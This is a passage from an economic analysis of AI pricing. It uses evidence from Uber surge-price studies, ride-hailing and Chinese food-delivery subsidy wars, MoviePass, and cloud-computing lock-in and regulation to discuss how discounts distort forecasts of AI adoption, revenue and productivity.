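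When demand exceeded the supply of drivers, Uber multiplied its ordinary fare by a "surge" factor. Riders who saw high surge prices differed from those who saw low ones, since many were travelling late at night or in the rush hour. But Uber calculated the factor to many decimal places and then rounded it, so 1.249 became 1.2 and 1.251 became 1.3. Conditions on the street were almost the same in both cases, so Cohen and colleagues could treat the difference in price as if it were random.

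At that threshold, the price rose by 8.3 percent and the share of people who requested a ride fell by about 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.36. Waiting times also dropped by a few seconds just above the thresholds because fewer people were competing for cars. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this, since shorter waits made the higher price more attractive. Most of their estimates were between 0.4 and 0.6, and the average was 0.55. Demand was least sensitive to price in Los Angeles, at 0.33. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity about twice the Uber average for companies that host the same AI model, whose customers can buy an identical product from another host.

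Cohen and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the difference between the most that riders would have paid and what they did pay. They measured it along the demand curve from the ordinary fare to 4.9 times that fare and assumed that nobody would pay more. The surplus came to $1.57 for each dollar spent at ordinary fares. Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, accounted for New York riders' option to switch to taxis and public transport and found a surplus of only 72 cents per dollar.

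Neither figure measures what society gained, because riders' surplus includes money from investors. Suppose a ride costs $14 to provide and sells for $10. Someone who values it at $20 gains $10, but $4 of that comes from investors. Selling the ride to someone who values it at less than $14 is a waste, and the same applies to underpriced AI.

How much of a subsidy is wasted depends on the price elasticity of demand. If rides had cost 40 percent more to provide than riders paid, charging the full cost would have cut trips by 17 percent at an elasticity of 0.55. Every 40 cents of subsidy would have given riders about 36 cents of benefit and wasted about 4 cents. At an elasticity of 2, charging the full cost would have halved trips, and about 11 of the 40 cents would have been wasted.

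The higher figure could be more accurate over several years. Surge prices lasted only minutes, so riders had no time to buy a car or move closer to a train station. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe their result, about $18 million, as what riders would lose if Uber stopped working for a day. The study also leaves out congestion and the effects of the taxi industry's response, according to CityLab (2016).

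### Did riders leave?

Ride-hailing in Chicago stopped growing before the average fare jumped. Trips levelled off at about 300,000 a day in 2018 and 2019, collapsed in 2020 and then recovered slowly. They averaged 243,555 a day in September 2026, 2.1 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to *Chicago Ridehail Charts* (2026). That is 19 percent below the 2018–2019 level. If a 25 percent rise in real fares caused the whole decline, the price elasticity of demand would be about 0.9.

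But the pandemic also reduced office commuting. Before the pandemic, half of Chicago's ride-hailing trips started or ended downtown (Fink, 2019, *Ride-Hailing Report Examines Effects on Chicago's Congestion*). Losing those commuters would have reduced ridership at any fare. The city also began charging a $1.50 congestion fee on some rides in January 2026. Fares have kept rising since 2024, so the true price increase is larger than the one in this calculation, and the elasticity would be lower.

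Driver shortages also raise fares and leave some people unable to get a car at any price, and both effects reduce trips. Fox Business' *Ride share prices for Uber, Lyft continue to spike nationwide* quotes an analyst who attributed the 2021 increase to returning demand meeting scarce supply. A shortage can explain that jump, but it explains less well why Chicago's fares were still high in 2024.

An earlier price rise in Chicago avoids both problems because it came before the pandemic and the shortage. Between 2018 and 2019, fares for shared rides rose significantly while solo fares stayed stable. Use of shared rides fell, as Reuters' *Uber increases fares for shared rides in Chicago* (2019) found in the city's data. The increases mainly affected low-income neighbourhoods, where people booked most of the shared rides, according to *Uber drives up prices for shared rides, Chicago data reveals*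 (Bellon, 2019), a version of the same story. Some of these riders probably switched to solo rides, so total ridership would have fallen by less than shared rides did.

Riders also report bigger changes than trip counts show. Most riders in the survey that Shibu describes said they had cut back because of higher prices, while Chicago's trips fell by only 2.1 percent in the year to September 2026. The survey and the city's data cover different people and periods, but the gap is a reason to be wary when AI customers say they will cancel.

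Uber's worldwide trip total is also a poor measure of price response. Trips rose by nearly a quarter in 2023, after the company had cut bonuses, but the total includes food deliveries and trips by customers returning after the pandemic. Overall, the evidence is consistent with a market that lost some rides when prices rose but kept most of them.

### Two mergers in China

In China, the subsidies shrank because the competitors merged. In early 2014, Didi Dache, backed by Tencent, and Kuaidi Dache, backed by Alibaba, started paying passengers and taxi drivers to use their apps. The backers also wanted people to adopt their mobile payment services, so they could benefit even from rides sold at a loss. The two companies merged in February 2015.

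Uber then competed with the merged company. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in early 2016 that it was losing $1 billion a year in China. In August, Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in return for a stake in the company, and agreed not to compete in China for seven years. Days before the sale, the Chinese government published rules banning ride-hailing companies from pricing below cost to drive out rivals.

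Didi's competition with Kuaidi and Uber ended in mergers, not bankruptcy. Each side could see that the other had enough money to continue, and merging ended the losses for both. Passengers soon complained of higher fares and longer waits, though some cities also began to require drivers to be local residents, which reduced the supply of cars. Despite Didi's dominance, Meituan, a food-delivery company with money from another business, launched a ride service in Shanghai in 2018 with fresh discounts, but it soon stopped expanding.

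### China's food-delivery war

Meituan later had to defend its market when the online retailer JD.com entered food delivery in early 2025 and Alibaba expanded its rival service a few months later. All three offered large discounts. The industry spent more than 200 billion yuan (about $28 billion) on the price war, according to *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. McDonald's chief executive said that for a time it was cheaper to have a meal delivered than to eat it in the restaurant, according to 界面新闻's *外卖大战熄火，咖啡快餐重新算账本* (2026).

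Restaurants helped pay for the delivery subsidies. 卢 (2026), in *外卖告别“越便宜越好”*, describes a Fudan University study which found that after the platforms increased their subsidies in July 2025, the average merchant's daily orders rose 7 percent, but its revenue fell about 4 percent and its profit fell 8.9 percent. In December 2025 the market regulator published requirements that limited platforms to three kinds of fee and barred them from passing the cost of promotions on to merchants. The regulator is also planning limits on large subsidies, according to 王 (2026) in *美团想起来自己是开公司的了*.

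By the third quarter of 2026 the discounts had shrunk. The table compares that quarter with the height of the discount war a year earlier. The Luckin figures come from 界面新闻, the marketing figures from 王, and the operating results from 凤凰网's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期* (2026).

| July–September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan's sales and marketing spending | 33.8bn yuan | 27.0bn yuan |
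| Operating result of Meituan's core local business | −14.1bn yuan | +5.7bn yuan |
| Luckin Coffee's same-store sales, change on the year | +14.3% | −11.1% |
| Luckin's delivery expenses | 2.89bn yuan | 1.79bn yuan |

Luckin's sales at comparable stores rose 14.3 percent with the subsidies and fell 11.1 percent without them, which left them only about 2 percent above their 2024 level. Anyone who had treated the 14.3 percent rise as a trend would have been badly wrong within a year. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, such as new Luckin branches taking customers from old ones. Store margins rose 5.8 percentage points as sales fell, because Luckin spent much less on delivery.

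Delivery sales of ordinary meals held up better than those of coffee. At Yum China, which runs KFC and Pizza Hut in China, delivery sales were still growing in the third quarter, though growth had slowed to 7 percent from 31 percent in the first. 每日经济新闻 reports that Meituan's rivals had used their subsidies mostly to win orders for cheap drinks, and that few of those customers came back. The article favors Meituan, but Luckin's figures support its account.

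Food-delivery orders could have fallen from their price-war peak and still be far above where they started. Brokers estimate that Meituan's orders in the third quarter of 2026 were still below those of a year earlier, when the price war was at its peak (王). Orders across the market rose from about 87 million a day in April 2025, when the price war had barely begun, to 130 million in April 2026, according to an industry association and Alibaba's delivery service (秦, 2026, *《2026线上餐饮行业观察》报告*).

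Comparing orders with their level before the subsidies is the better way to judge whether subsidies built a lasting habit, and by that measure they may have. But April 2026 is too early for a final answer because the platforms were still offering some discounts. Alibaba's delivery service also has an interest in showing that its spending worked. Order counts also give a 9-yuan drink the same weight as a family dinner. The share of Meituan's restaurant orders under 15 yuan halved in 2026, according to 卢, so revenue held up better than the number of orders.

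### MoviePass

Some products lose nearly all their customers when the subsidy ends. In August 2017 the American company MoviePass cut the price of its subscription, which let members see a film in a cinema every day, to $9.95 a month. It paid cinemas the full ticket price for most visits, about $9, so it lost money on anyone who went more than once a month. Membership rose from about 20,000 to more than 3 million in less than a year. The company then blocked some popular films and limited members to three a month. By the spring of 2019 membership had reportedly fallen to about 225,000, and the service closed that September.

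Members left because of the price, but also because the service had become unreliable. People still wanted a flat-rate cinema plan after MoviePass closed. The cinema chain AMC launched its own in 2018 at about twice the price, and hundreds of thousands of people joined. AMC could afford this because filling an otherwise empty seat cost it far less than the ticket price that MoviePass had to pay.

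An AI company that sells flat-rate access to its own models is in AMC's position, at least when it has idle chips, while one that buys its tokens from others at API prices is closer to MoviePass. This may be one reason why Cursor switched to an allowance priced at API rates while OpenAI and Anthropic still sell more generous personal plans.

### When the alternative shrinks

Customers can become dependent on a service without losing any skill if the alternative disappears. New York's yellow taxis made about 165 million trips in 2014 and 84 million in 2019. The price of a medallion, the permit to operate a yellow taxi, fell from more than $1 million to less than $200,000. In Chicago, ride-hailing trips nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2018, and Fink reports that ride-hailing also took passengers from public transport.

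Suppose a taxi costs $15 and Uber arrives five minutes sooner, which is worth $2 to the rider. Uber can charge up to $17. If half the taxis disappear and the wait for one grows by ten minutes, worth another $4, Uber can charge up to $21 for the same service. Riders who kept using taxis also wait longer. One rider can't prevent this by refusing the discount, because the number of taxis depends on what other riders do.

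Subsidies caused only part of the taxis' decline. Many riders preferred an app that showed them where the car was and took payment automatically, and would have switched without a discount. Taxis can also return if ride-hailing prices rise far enough, because a driver with a permit and a car can start work quickly. In New York, some taxis joined Uber after it agreed in 2022 to list yellow cabs in its app.

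Human work that competes with AI could shrink in the same way. If cheap machine translation drives translators out of the profession, a publisher that never used it will also have fewer to hire. Training new ones takes years, so translators would return more slowly than taxis. A company that dismisses its translators can weigh the risk of not finding replacements later, but it has no reason to consider the same risk to the publisher.

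### How far the comparison with AI goes

Uber's biggest cost was drivers' time, which doesn't get cheaper each year. A ride service that charges $10 for a trip that costs $14 to provide would take almost 17 years to break even if drivers became 2 percent more productive a year and nothing else changed. An AI service with the same price and cost would break even in one year if the cost of computing fell by 30 percent a year. Sevilla and colleagues think running a model could become many times cheaper each year, which would close the gap sooner. Uber needed higher fares, lower driver pay or both to end its losses, but an AI company may be able to keep its price and wait for its costs to fall.

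This advantage disappears if customers use more computing as it gets cheaper. An Uber rider has little reason to take twice as many rides every year, but a customer who adopts AI agents could easily double their use. The service in the example would then cost $19.60 after a year, even with cheaper computing. Uber could also become profitable once fares covered the cost of running the service, while an AI company has to keep paying for new models.

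Local networks make ride-hailing easier to dominate than AI. A new ride-hailing company needs enough drivers in every neighbourhood to keep waits short enough to attract riders, and it has to recruit them city by city. AI suppliers face no close equivalent, since a data centre can serve customers thousands of miles away. An AI supplier that charged much more than cost would therefore probably attract competitors faster than Uber did.

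Ride-hailing also shows that easy switching does not protect customers when every supplier raises its prices. Many riders have both Uber and Lyft on their phones and can compare prices in seconds, yet fares rose at both.

China's food-delivery price war may be the closest match for AI. Alibaba and JD.com could fund discounts from their other businesses, as Google can, and the price war eased without any of the main rivals leaving the market. Afterwards customers paid more, and the cheapest orders dwindled while most of the more expensive ones remained. If AI follows this pattern, trivial requests and duplicate subscriptions would go first, and usage counts would fall further than revenue. But the regulator pushed the Chinese platforms to cut their subsidies, and no government is doing the same to AI companies.

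## Cloud computing: low entry prices and the cost of leaving

Cloud customers rent servers, storage and databases over the internet, mostly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The list prices of these basic services fell for years, but very few customers ever change supplier. Ride-hailing passengers, by contrast, could change apps in seconds and still ended up paying more. The same three cloud companies now sell AI, often under the same contracts, so the history of cloud prices is more relevant to AI than the history of ride-hailing prices.

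### Credits, price cuts and commitments

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened in 2006, and Microsoft and Google entered the market two years later. All three give start-ups credits that cover a limited amount of use and usually expire after a year or two. AWS has offered start-ups up to $100,000, and Google has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000.

A credit costs the provider less than its face value. Suppose a provider gives 100 start-ups $10,000 each in credits and spends 60 cents to supply a dollar's worth of services at list price, so the credits cost it $600,000. If five of the start-ups grow into customers that each spend $100,000 a year, the provider earns $200,000 a year after costs and recovers the $600,000 in three years without raising prices. The start-up can see on each bill what its use would cost without the credits, which few taxi passengers could do with their subsidised fares.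 It may still build something it can't afford, because the credits cover the bill for now.

AWS cut prices for established customers 44 times in six years, according to Business Insider's *This One Chart Shows The Vicious Price War*. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (2021; working paper 2018), Byrne, Corrado and Sichel measured the size of these cuts using old AWS price pages from the Internet Archive. They compared prices for rented machines and databases in neighbouring quarters and adjusted for features such as processor power and memory, so a better machine at the same price counts as a price cut.

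| AWS product | Average yearly price change to the end of 2013 | Average yearly price change, 2014–2016 | Largest fall in one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (rented machines) | −5.1% | −10.5% | −28%, early 2014 |
| Database | −3.3% | −22.6% | −41%, spring 2014 |
| Storage | −12.1% | −25.1% | −65% for the first terabyte, early 2014 |

The compute figure for 2014–2016 looks too low. The quarterly index in the same study fell from 78 at the end of 2013 to 49 at the end of 2016, or about 14 percent a year. Nearly all the fall came in two steps, at the start of 2014 and the start of 2016, with no change in the seven quarters between. Microsoft began posting its cloud prices online in early 2014, and Google did so later that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was partly responding to them.

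These are list prices for machines rented by the hour with no commitment. Customers who reserved machines in advance paid less. The study has no sales figures, so a rarely used machine counts as much as a popular one. Much of the 2014 fall came from new types of machine that did far more for about the same price. Customers had to move their work to these machines to benefit fully, much as AI customers often have to change models to get a lower price.

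Fortune (2016) reported that computing and storage had become cheaper but networking, workflow and data analysis had not, and called the price of moving data out of a cloud "downright breathtaking".

Cloud providers give large customers discounts for committed spending. Suppose a company commits to buying $1 million of services a year at list prices and gets 10 percent off everything, so it pays $900,000. A rival wants $300,000 of that work. If the company moves the work, it loses the discount and pays $700,000 for the rest, so the rival has to charge less than $200,000, a third below list price, for the move to save any money.

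The *Cloud services market study final report* by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, warned that such discounts can push customers towards a single cloud. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then investigated and was less worried. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that committed-spend agreements influence where customers put their work, but that rivals can compete against them profitably. In the example, a rival whose costs are 60 cents per dollar of list price would spend $180,000 on the work and could still make a small profit. The CMA also found that credits were not harming competition, though it thought they could if they grew or covered more.

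### Was cloud sold below cost?

Amazon began publishing AWS's results in 2015, with figures going back to 2013. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published figures for its cloud unit from 2018 on. The table shows operating margins from the two companies' annual reports. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, including staff and research.

| Year | AWS | Google Cloud |
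|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10% | not published |
| 2016 | 25% | not published |
| 2018 | 28% | −74% |
| 2020 | 30% | −43% |
| 2023 | 27% | 5% |
| 2024 | 37% | 14% |

AWS was profitable even in 2014, the year of the price war, though its margin excluding stock-based compensation fell to 14 percent from 22 percent in 2013. CloudPundit's *AWS 2Q14 and why the sky is not falling* (2014) attributed that spring's weak results to the price cuts and noted that usage was still growing enormously. AWS may have made losses before 2013, but Amazon didn't report its results separately for those years.

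Margins then widened while prices kept falling. Compute prices in the index were 13 percent lower in 2016 than in 2014. If that was typical of everything AWS sold, a rise in margin from 10 to 25 percent means that its cost per unit fell by about 28 percent. Database and storage prices fell by more, so costs may have fallen further. Customers of a business like this can pay less every year and still pay more than they would in a more competitive market. This kind of recoupment differs from Uber's because it doesn't require raising prices.

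Google Cloud was more like Uber. It lost roughly $20 billion from 2018 to 2022, which Google's advertising business could easily cover, and earned its first annual profit in 2023. Much of the improvement came from growth, as revenue rose from $13 billion in 2020 to $33 billion in 2023. Google also raised some storage and data-transfer prices in late 2022. In 2023, Alphabet began spreading the cost of its servers over six years instead of four, which cut the whole company's depreciation that year by $3.9 billion. The cloud unit's profit was only $1.7 billion, so even a modest share of that reduction would have made up a substantial part of it.

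The main difference from ride-hailing is that AWS, the leading cloud company, didn't need investors to pay for its low prices, while Uber and Lyft were both losing money. AI companies fall at various points between these cases. For each dollar of revenue, AWS spent about 90 cents in 2014, Google Cloud spent $1.43 in 2020, and OpenAI spent $2.60 in 2025. Anthropic spent about $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026, which is much closer to AWS's figure.

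### How leaving became costly

Cloud providers usually let customers bring data in free but charge an egress fee to take it out. At AWS's ordinary US list prices, storing 100 terabytes costs about $2,300 a month, and sending all of it out over the internet costs about $8,000. A company that leaves for good pays that fee once, and it is less than four months' storage, but a company that keeps its data at AWS and analyses all of it every month on a rival's cloud pays it every month. The fee therefore discourages using two clouds at once more than it discourages leaving.

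It is hard to say what the egress fee covers. According to the CMA's *Appendix Q Analysis of cloud providers cost of egress*, several providers said that the same equipment generally carries data in both directions, but they charge only for outgoing data. A provider could answer that customers send out far more data than they bring in, so outgoing traffic determines how much equipment it has to buy. That would justify some fee, though not necessarily one large enough for customers to notice.

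Rewriting software to switch clouds can cost much more than moving data. A program that runs on an ordinary rented Linux machine will run on almost any cloud, but one built around a provider's own database or event system may need months of work, because rivals' versions store data differently and respond to different commands. Customers often choose these services to save staff time, but using them makes the cloud harder to leave. The CMA adds that the skills employees learn on one cloud don't transfer to another, and that network delays make it awkward to split an application between two clouds.

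### The British investigation

In its final decision, published on July 31, 2025, the CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. Larger customers are more likely to use several clouds, but they still spend most of their money with one. AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing infrastructure in the UK and European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10 percent.

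Satisfied customers stay too, so a switching rate below 1 percent doesn't prove that customers are trapped. The CMA also bases its case on the barriers and on profits. It reports that AWS and Microsoft have for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, the return investors require for the risk they take. This test is broader than operating margin because it counts the money tied up in data centres. But the result depends on how the CMA valued those assets, and the CMA's *Appendix E Profitability analysis* records that Microsoft said it had no operating profit figure for Azure alone. The CMA didn't calculate a return for Google, whose past returns would have been negative.

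Cloud providers' market shares have changed even though customers rarely switch. Since 2020 Microsoft's share of infrastructure has grown and AWS's has fallen. UK spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30 percent a year over that period, to £10.5 billion in 2024, so providers could gain share by winning new work. That fits the theory that switching costs do less harm in a fast-growing market. It also suggests that the harm could increase as growth slows and there are fewer new customers to compete for. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent too high would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, though it didn't claim that prices were too high by that amount.

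The CMA also objected to Microsoft's software licensing. Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charges its own cloud customers, which makes rival clouds look expensive to anyone who depends on that software.

Microsoft and AWS both rejected the findings, as ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* and City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance* reported. Microsoft said that cloud had never been so competitive, pointed to record investment in AI, and complained that the recommendations left out Google. AWS said that the proposed action was unwarranted and ignored how much choice customers have. Falling prices and heavy investment partly support their objections, but neither rules out returns well above the cost of capital.

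The CMA's investigators had recommended that its board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules. In March 2026 the board chose voluntary steps instead, and Kirkwood (2026) says this started a debate about whether the regulator was doing enough. Under the steps listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), customers in Britain who switch, even if they move only one service, pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Customers who use several clouds pay no more than the cost of the transfer. The head of Civo, a small British cloud company, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have any real effect, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*.

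In October the CMA reported that AWS and Microsoft had dropped their switching fees and begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. It still wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds, and it will report again in spring 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). It has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. A CMA questionnaire on how easily developers can switch closed on December 3 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*). There are no figures yet on whether more customers are leaving.

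### Europe's switching rules

The European Union regulates cloud switching through its Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. Until January 12, 2027, they may charge for switching only what it directly costs them. From that date they may not charge for it at all, including egress fees.

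The ban on switching charges leaves some barriers in place. A provider may still pass on the cost of data transfers to a customer who uses two clouds at the same time. The Act also doesn't treat early-termination penalties as switching charges, so a customer with two years left on a commitment could move its data free and still owe the penalty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would exempt some custom-made services and smaller providers from most switching duties under older contracts but keep the ban on switching charges.

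Some critics think regulators have concentrated on the wrong barrier. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address how cloud companies bundle their products. The ban saves the company with 100 terabytes a one-time $8,000, enough to pay an engineer for only a short time.

Further rules may address the other barriers to switching. On December 8, 2026, the EU designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services to be designated. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the difficulty of switching away from proprietary features as one reason. The companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends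 DMA Oversight*, explains that they must let customers transfer their data continuously and switch between software offered through their clouds. Few of the law's other articles were written for cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating how well the law suits the cloud market.

### A company that left

37signals, which makes the project-management tool Basecamp, announced in 2022 that it would leave the cloud, where it was spending about $3.2 million a year. It bought about $700,000 of servers, moved seven applications onto them by the summer of 2023, and reported that its cloud bill for 2024 was down to $1.3 million, nearly all for file storage. It then spent about $1.5 million on equipment to replace the cloud storage too, and expected to save more than $10 million over five years.

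Long-term commitments kept 37signals paying AWS until the end of 2023, months after it had moved its applications. The egress fee for transferring its stored files out would have been about $250,000, but AWS agreed to waive it. The software moved quickly, probably because 37signals had built little of it around AWS's own services.

These figures come from 37signals, whose co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson campaigns for other companies to leave the cloud. AWS's operating margin in 2023 was 27 percent, or about $500,000 of the $1.9 million a year that 37signals stopped paying, so most of the saving must have come from something other than AWS overcharging. The company already had room in rented data centres and staff who knew how to run servers, and its workload was steady, so it gained little from being able to rent more machines at short notice. A start-up with unpredictable traffic and no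 such staff might lose money by copying it.

### What carries over to AI

Cloud companies can sell AI cheaply to keep customers who pay for other things. Sacra's *Cloud Providers Subsidize AI Inference* argues that they can offer inference at cost and profit from storage, databases and security. It reports that Google counts some AI use towards committed-spend discounts and that Microsoft lets customers pay for AI with money they have already deposited for Azure. This evidence shows that the companies have a reason to sell AI at a thin margin, but not how often they do.

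A company that has committed to spend $1 million a year with its cloud provider but expects to use only $850,000 can spend the other $150,000 on AI at no extra cost. The $150,000 then looks like demand for AI at list prices, though the company might have bought none at that price. Start-up credits have the same effect. In 2024 AWS began letting start-ups spend its credits on models from Anthropic, Meta and others, and said it had given out more than $6 billion in credits over ten years.

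These arrangements tie the customer to a cloud more than to a model, since each of the three clouds sells models from several companies. It is less clear how much AI itself will tie customers to a cloud. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in the choice of provider but expected that role to grow. By December 2026 the European Commission had concluded that large investments in AI were reinforcing customers' dependence on AWS and Azure.

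Egress fees are a poor guide to the cost of leaving an AI supplier, because model calls usually leave little data to move. Companies need the years of records in their databases, but most prompts are useless once the model has answered them. Even if a company wanted to keep them, a million requests of 10,000 tokens each contain only about 40 gigabytes of text. Sending that much out of AWS at 9 cents a gigabyte would cost $3.60, while having Sonnet 5.5 read it would cost $20,000. No company would stay with an AI supplier to avoid such a small fee. The exceptions are stored memory and fine-tuned models, which already make some AI suppliers harder to leave.

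The company's own data may be the stronger tie to its cloud provider. An AI agent that answers questions about sales needs permission to read the sales database. The provider that hosts the database also controls those permissions, so it can make its own AI tools the easiest to connect. The CMA plans to check whether customers who use Microsoft's business software can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot.

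AI could also make clouds easier to leave. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching to some degree, and Microsoft and AWS now offer AI tools that help with a move. Suppose rewriting an application for another cloud costs $500,000 and saves $100,000 a year. The company would recover the cost in five years. If an agent cut the cost to $100,000, the company would recover it in one year, and its current provider would have to offer a better price to keep it.

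## Forecasts: how discounted prices distort predictions of AI's spread and economic effect

Nearly all forecasts of AI's growth depend on its price, though few mention it. A curve fitted to user numbers includes the effect of free accounts, and an estimate of how much work AI could take over depends on what AI is assumed to cost compared with a worker. Discounts distort some forecasts far more than others, and some are probably too low.

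### Adoption curves

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard model of how a new product spreads in 1969. In it, some people adopt on their own initiative and others because people around them already have. The chance that someone who hasn't yet adopted will do so in a given year is

a + b × F

where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, a measures initiative and b measures imitation. Take an AI service that 100 million people will eventually use, with a at 0.02 and b at 0.4. Once 10 million have joined, each of the other 90 million has a 6 percent chance of joining within a year, so about 5.4 million do.

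The model leaves out price, yet it fits the sales of many products whose prices fell steeply. Bass, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain explained why in 1994. They multiplied the chance of adoption by a factor that depends on how fast the price is changing. If the factor is 1 when the price is steady and 1.5 when the price halves every year, adoption runs 50 percent faster during the price fall. The factor stays the same as long as the price keeps falling at the same percentage rate, so a forecaster who leaves out price will estimate a and b 50 percent higher, at 0.03 and 0.6.

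That forecaster predicts 8.1 million new users in the year after the total reaches 10 million. If the price stops falling, 5.4 million join. If the price rises by half and the factor drops to 0.5, 2.7 million join. The original curve fits the past data perfectly, but its forecast is wrong in both cases because it assumes the price will keep halving.

Even the version of the Bass model that includes price suits AI subscriptions poorly. In that version, price changes speed up or slow adoption but leave the eventual market at 100 million, whereas some people who use a free chatbot would never pay for one. Bass modelled first purchases of durable goods such as refrigerators, so the model doesn't account for cancellations. MoviePass's membership would have looked like the early part of a Bass curve until the company limited the service.

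### Revenue and data centres

Ending a discount can raise revenue while reducing use. When a price that covers 60 percent of cost rises to full cost, use falls 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, but revenue rises 43 percent. At an elasticity of 1.1, revenue falls by only 5 percent. A revenue forecast based on discounted prices can therefore be too low even when the matching forecast of use is too high.

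Price rises also temporarily increase revenue growth. If a supplier earns a tenth of its revenue from customers on cheap plans and triples their rate, its revenue rises by 20 percent without any new users or requests, provided those customers keep using the product as before. Anyone who extrapolates that growth rate wrongly assumes that the supplier can repeat the increase next quarter.

Such an extrapolation can fail within a quarter, as it would have for Anthropic's revenue. That revenue grew 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the company was moving business customers from generous plans to API prices. The same growth rate would have produced about $29 billion in the third quarter, but revenue was $17.0 billion. Price cuts and discounts explain only about $0.6 billion of the shortfall. Most of it came from assuming that the second quarter's exceptional growth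 would continue.

Forecasts of data-centre demand usually start from chips and construction. *Energy and AI* (2025), from the International Energy Agency, projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. A discounted request uses as much electricity as a profitable one, so subsidies don't make the 2024 figure wrong. They do affect forecasts for later years, because companies order chips based on expected sales. The agency's scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

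Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion annualized in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it would reach about $640 billion a year in two more years, more than nine times the company's present annualized revenue. Customers would have to spend far more to support that growth, or investors would have to cover the difference.

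An AI company signs computing contracts based on its own sales forecast, so the contracts are not independent evidence of future demand, though forecasters sometimes treat them that way. If the sales forecast is based on use at discounted prices, the contracts repeat its error. Owners of unneeded data centres might cut rents to fill them. AI would then get cheaper and some of the predicted demand would appear, at a loss to the people who financed the buildings.

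### Which tasks are cheap enough to automate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known estimates of AI's economic effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI will change by the average cost saving on that work. He took 19.9 percent as the share of work exposed to AI and assumed that automating 23 percent of it would be profitable within ten years, so AI would change 4.6 percent of all work. Trials suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs, or some 14.4 percent of total costs once capital is included. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

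Price affects Acemoglu's estimate mainly through the 23 percent figure, which comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). In that paper, Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied which visual tasks, such as inspecting products, would be cheaper for American businesses to give to a machine. Most of the cost they counted was for building and adapting a system for one workplace. Discounts on chatbots and API tokens barely affect the figure, so removing them wouldn't make Acemoglu's estimate smaller.

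A general language model needs much less adaptation than the systems Svanberg and colleagues costed, so 23 percent may be too low for office work. The figure also depends heavily on how fast costs are assumed to fall. They calculated that if costs halved every year, machines would have the advantage in half of the visual tasks by 2026. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's method with a wider set of assumptions, including a profitable share of up to 80 percent as computing gets cheaper. They estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Raising the profitable share from 23 to 80 percent alone multiplies the result by 3.5, so an error in the predicted cost of AI matters much more than the size of today's discount.

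A smaller problem with the 27 percent saving is that the trials measured the time workers saved but not what the tool cost. If a worker costs $3,000 a month and gets 14 percent more done, the gain is worth $420 a month, or $390 after a $30 subscription. If the true cost were $90 and the employer paid it in full, the gain would still be $330, so pricing the tool at a third of its cost inflates the net benefit by less than a fifth.

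The answer changes when AI does most of the work itself. Suppose a person can write a short report for $60. An AI attempt costs $2 in tokens and $10 of someone's time to check, and 60 percent of attempts are good enough, so a usable report costs $20 on average. Tripling the token price raises that to about $27, still less than half the cost of the human report. For a long programming job that a person would do for $900, suppose each AI attempt uses $300 of tokens and needs $100 of checking, with the same success rate. A usable result then costs $667 on average at present prices and $1,667 at triple the token price. A forecaster using present prices would therefore predict that AI takes over the job, even though it would cost more than a person at the higher price.

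Which price a forecaster uses matters as much as the discount. Compared with a programmer who costs $10,000 a month, a fully used Claude plan looks 50 times cheaper at its $200 fee, five times cheaper at its estimated serving cost of $2,000, and only slightly cheaper at its API value of $8,000. For forecasting what competition might eventually lead to, serving cost is probably the best choice, because the API price would make AI look too expensive and the subscription fee would make it look too cheap.

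### How fast AI is getting cheaper

People who think subsidies are harmless often point to falling prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate uses the cheapest way of reaching each score and counts all the tokens needed, so a low price per token doesn't hide the cost of a model that uses more of them.

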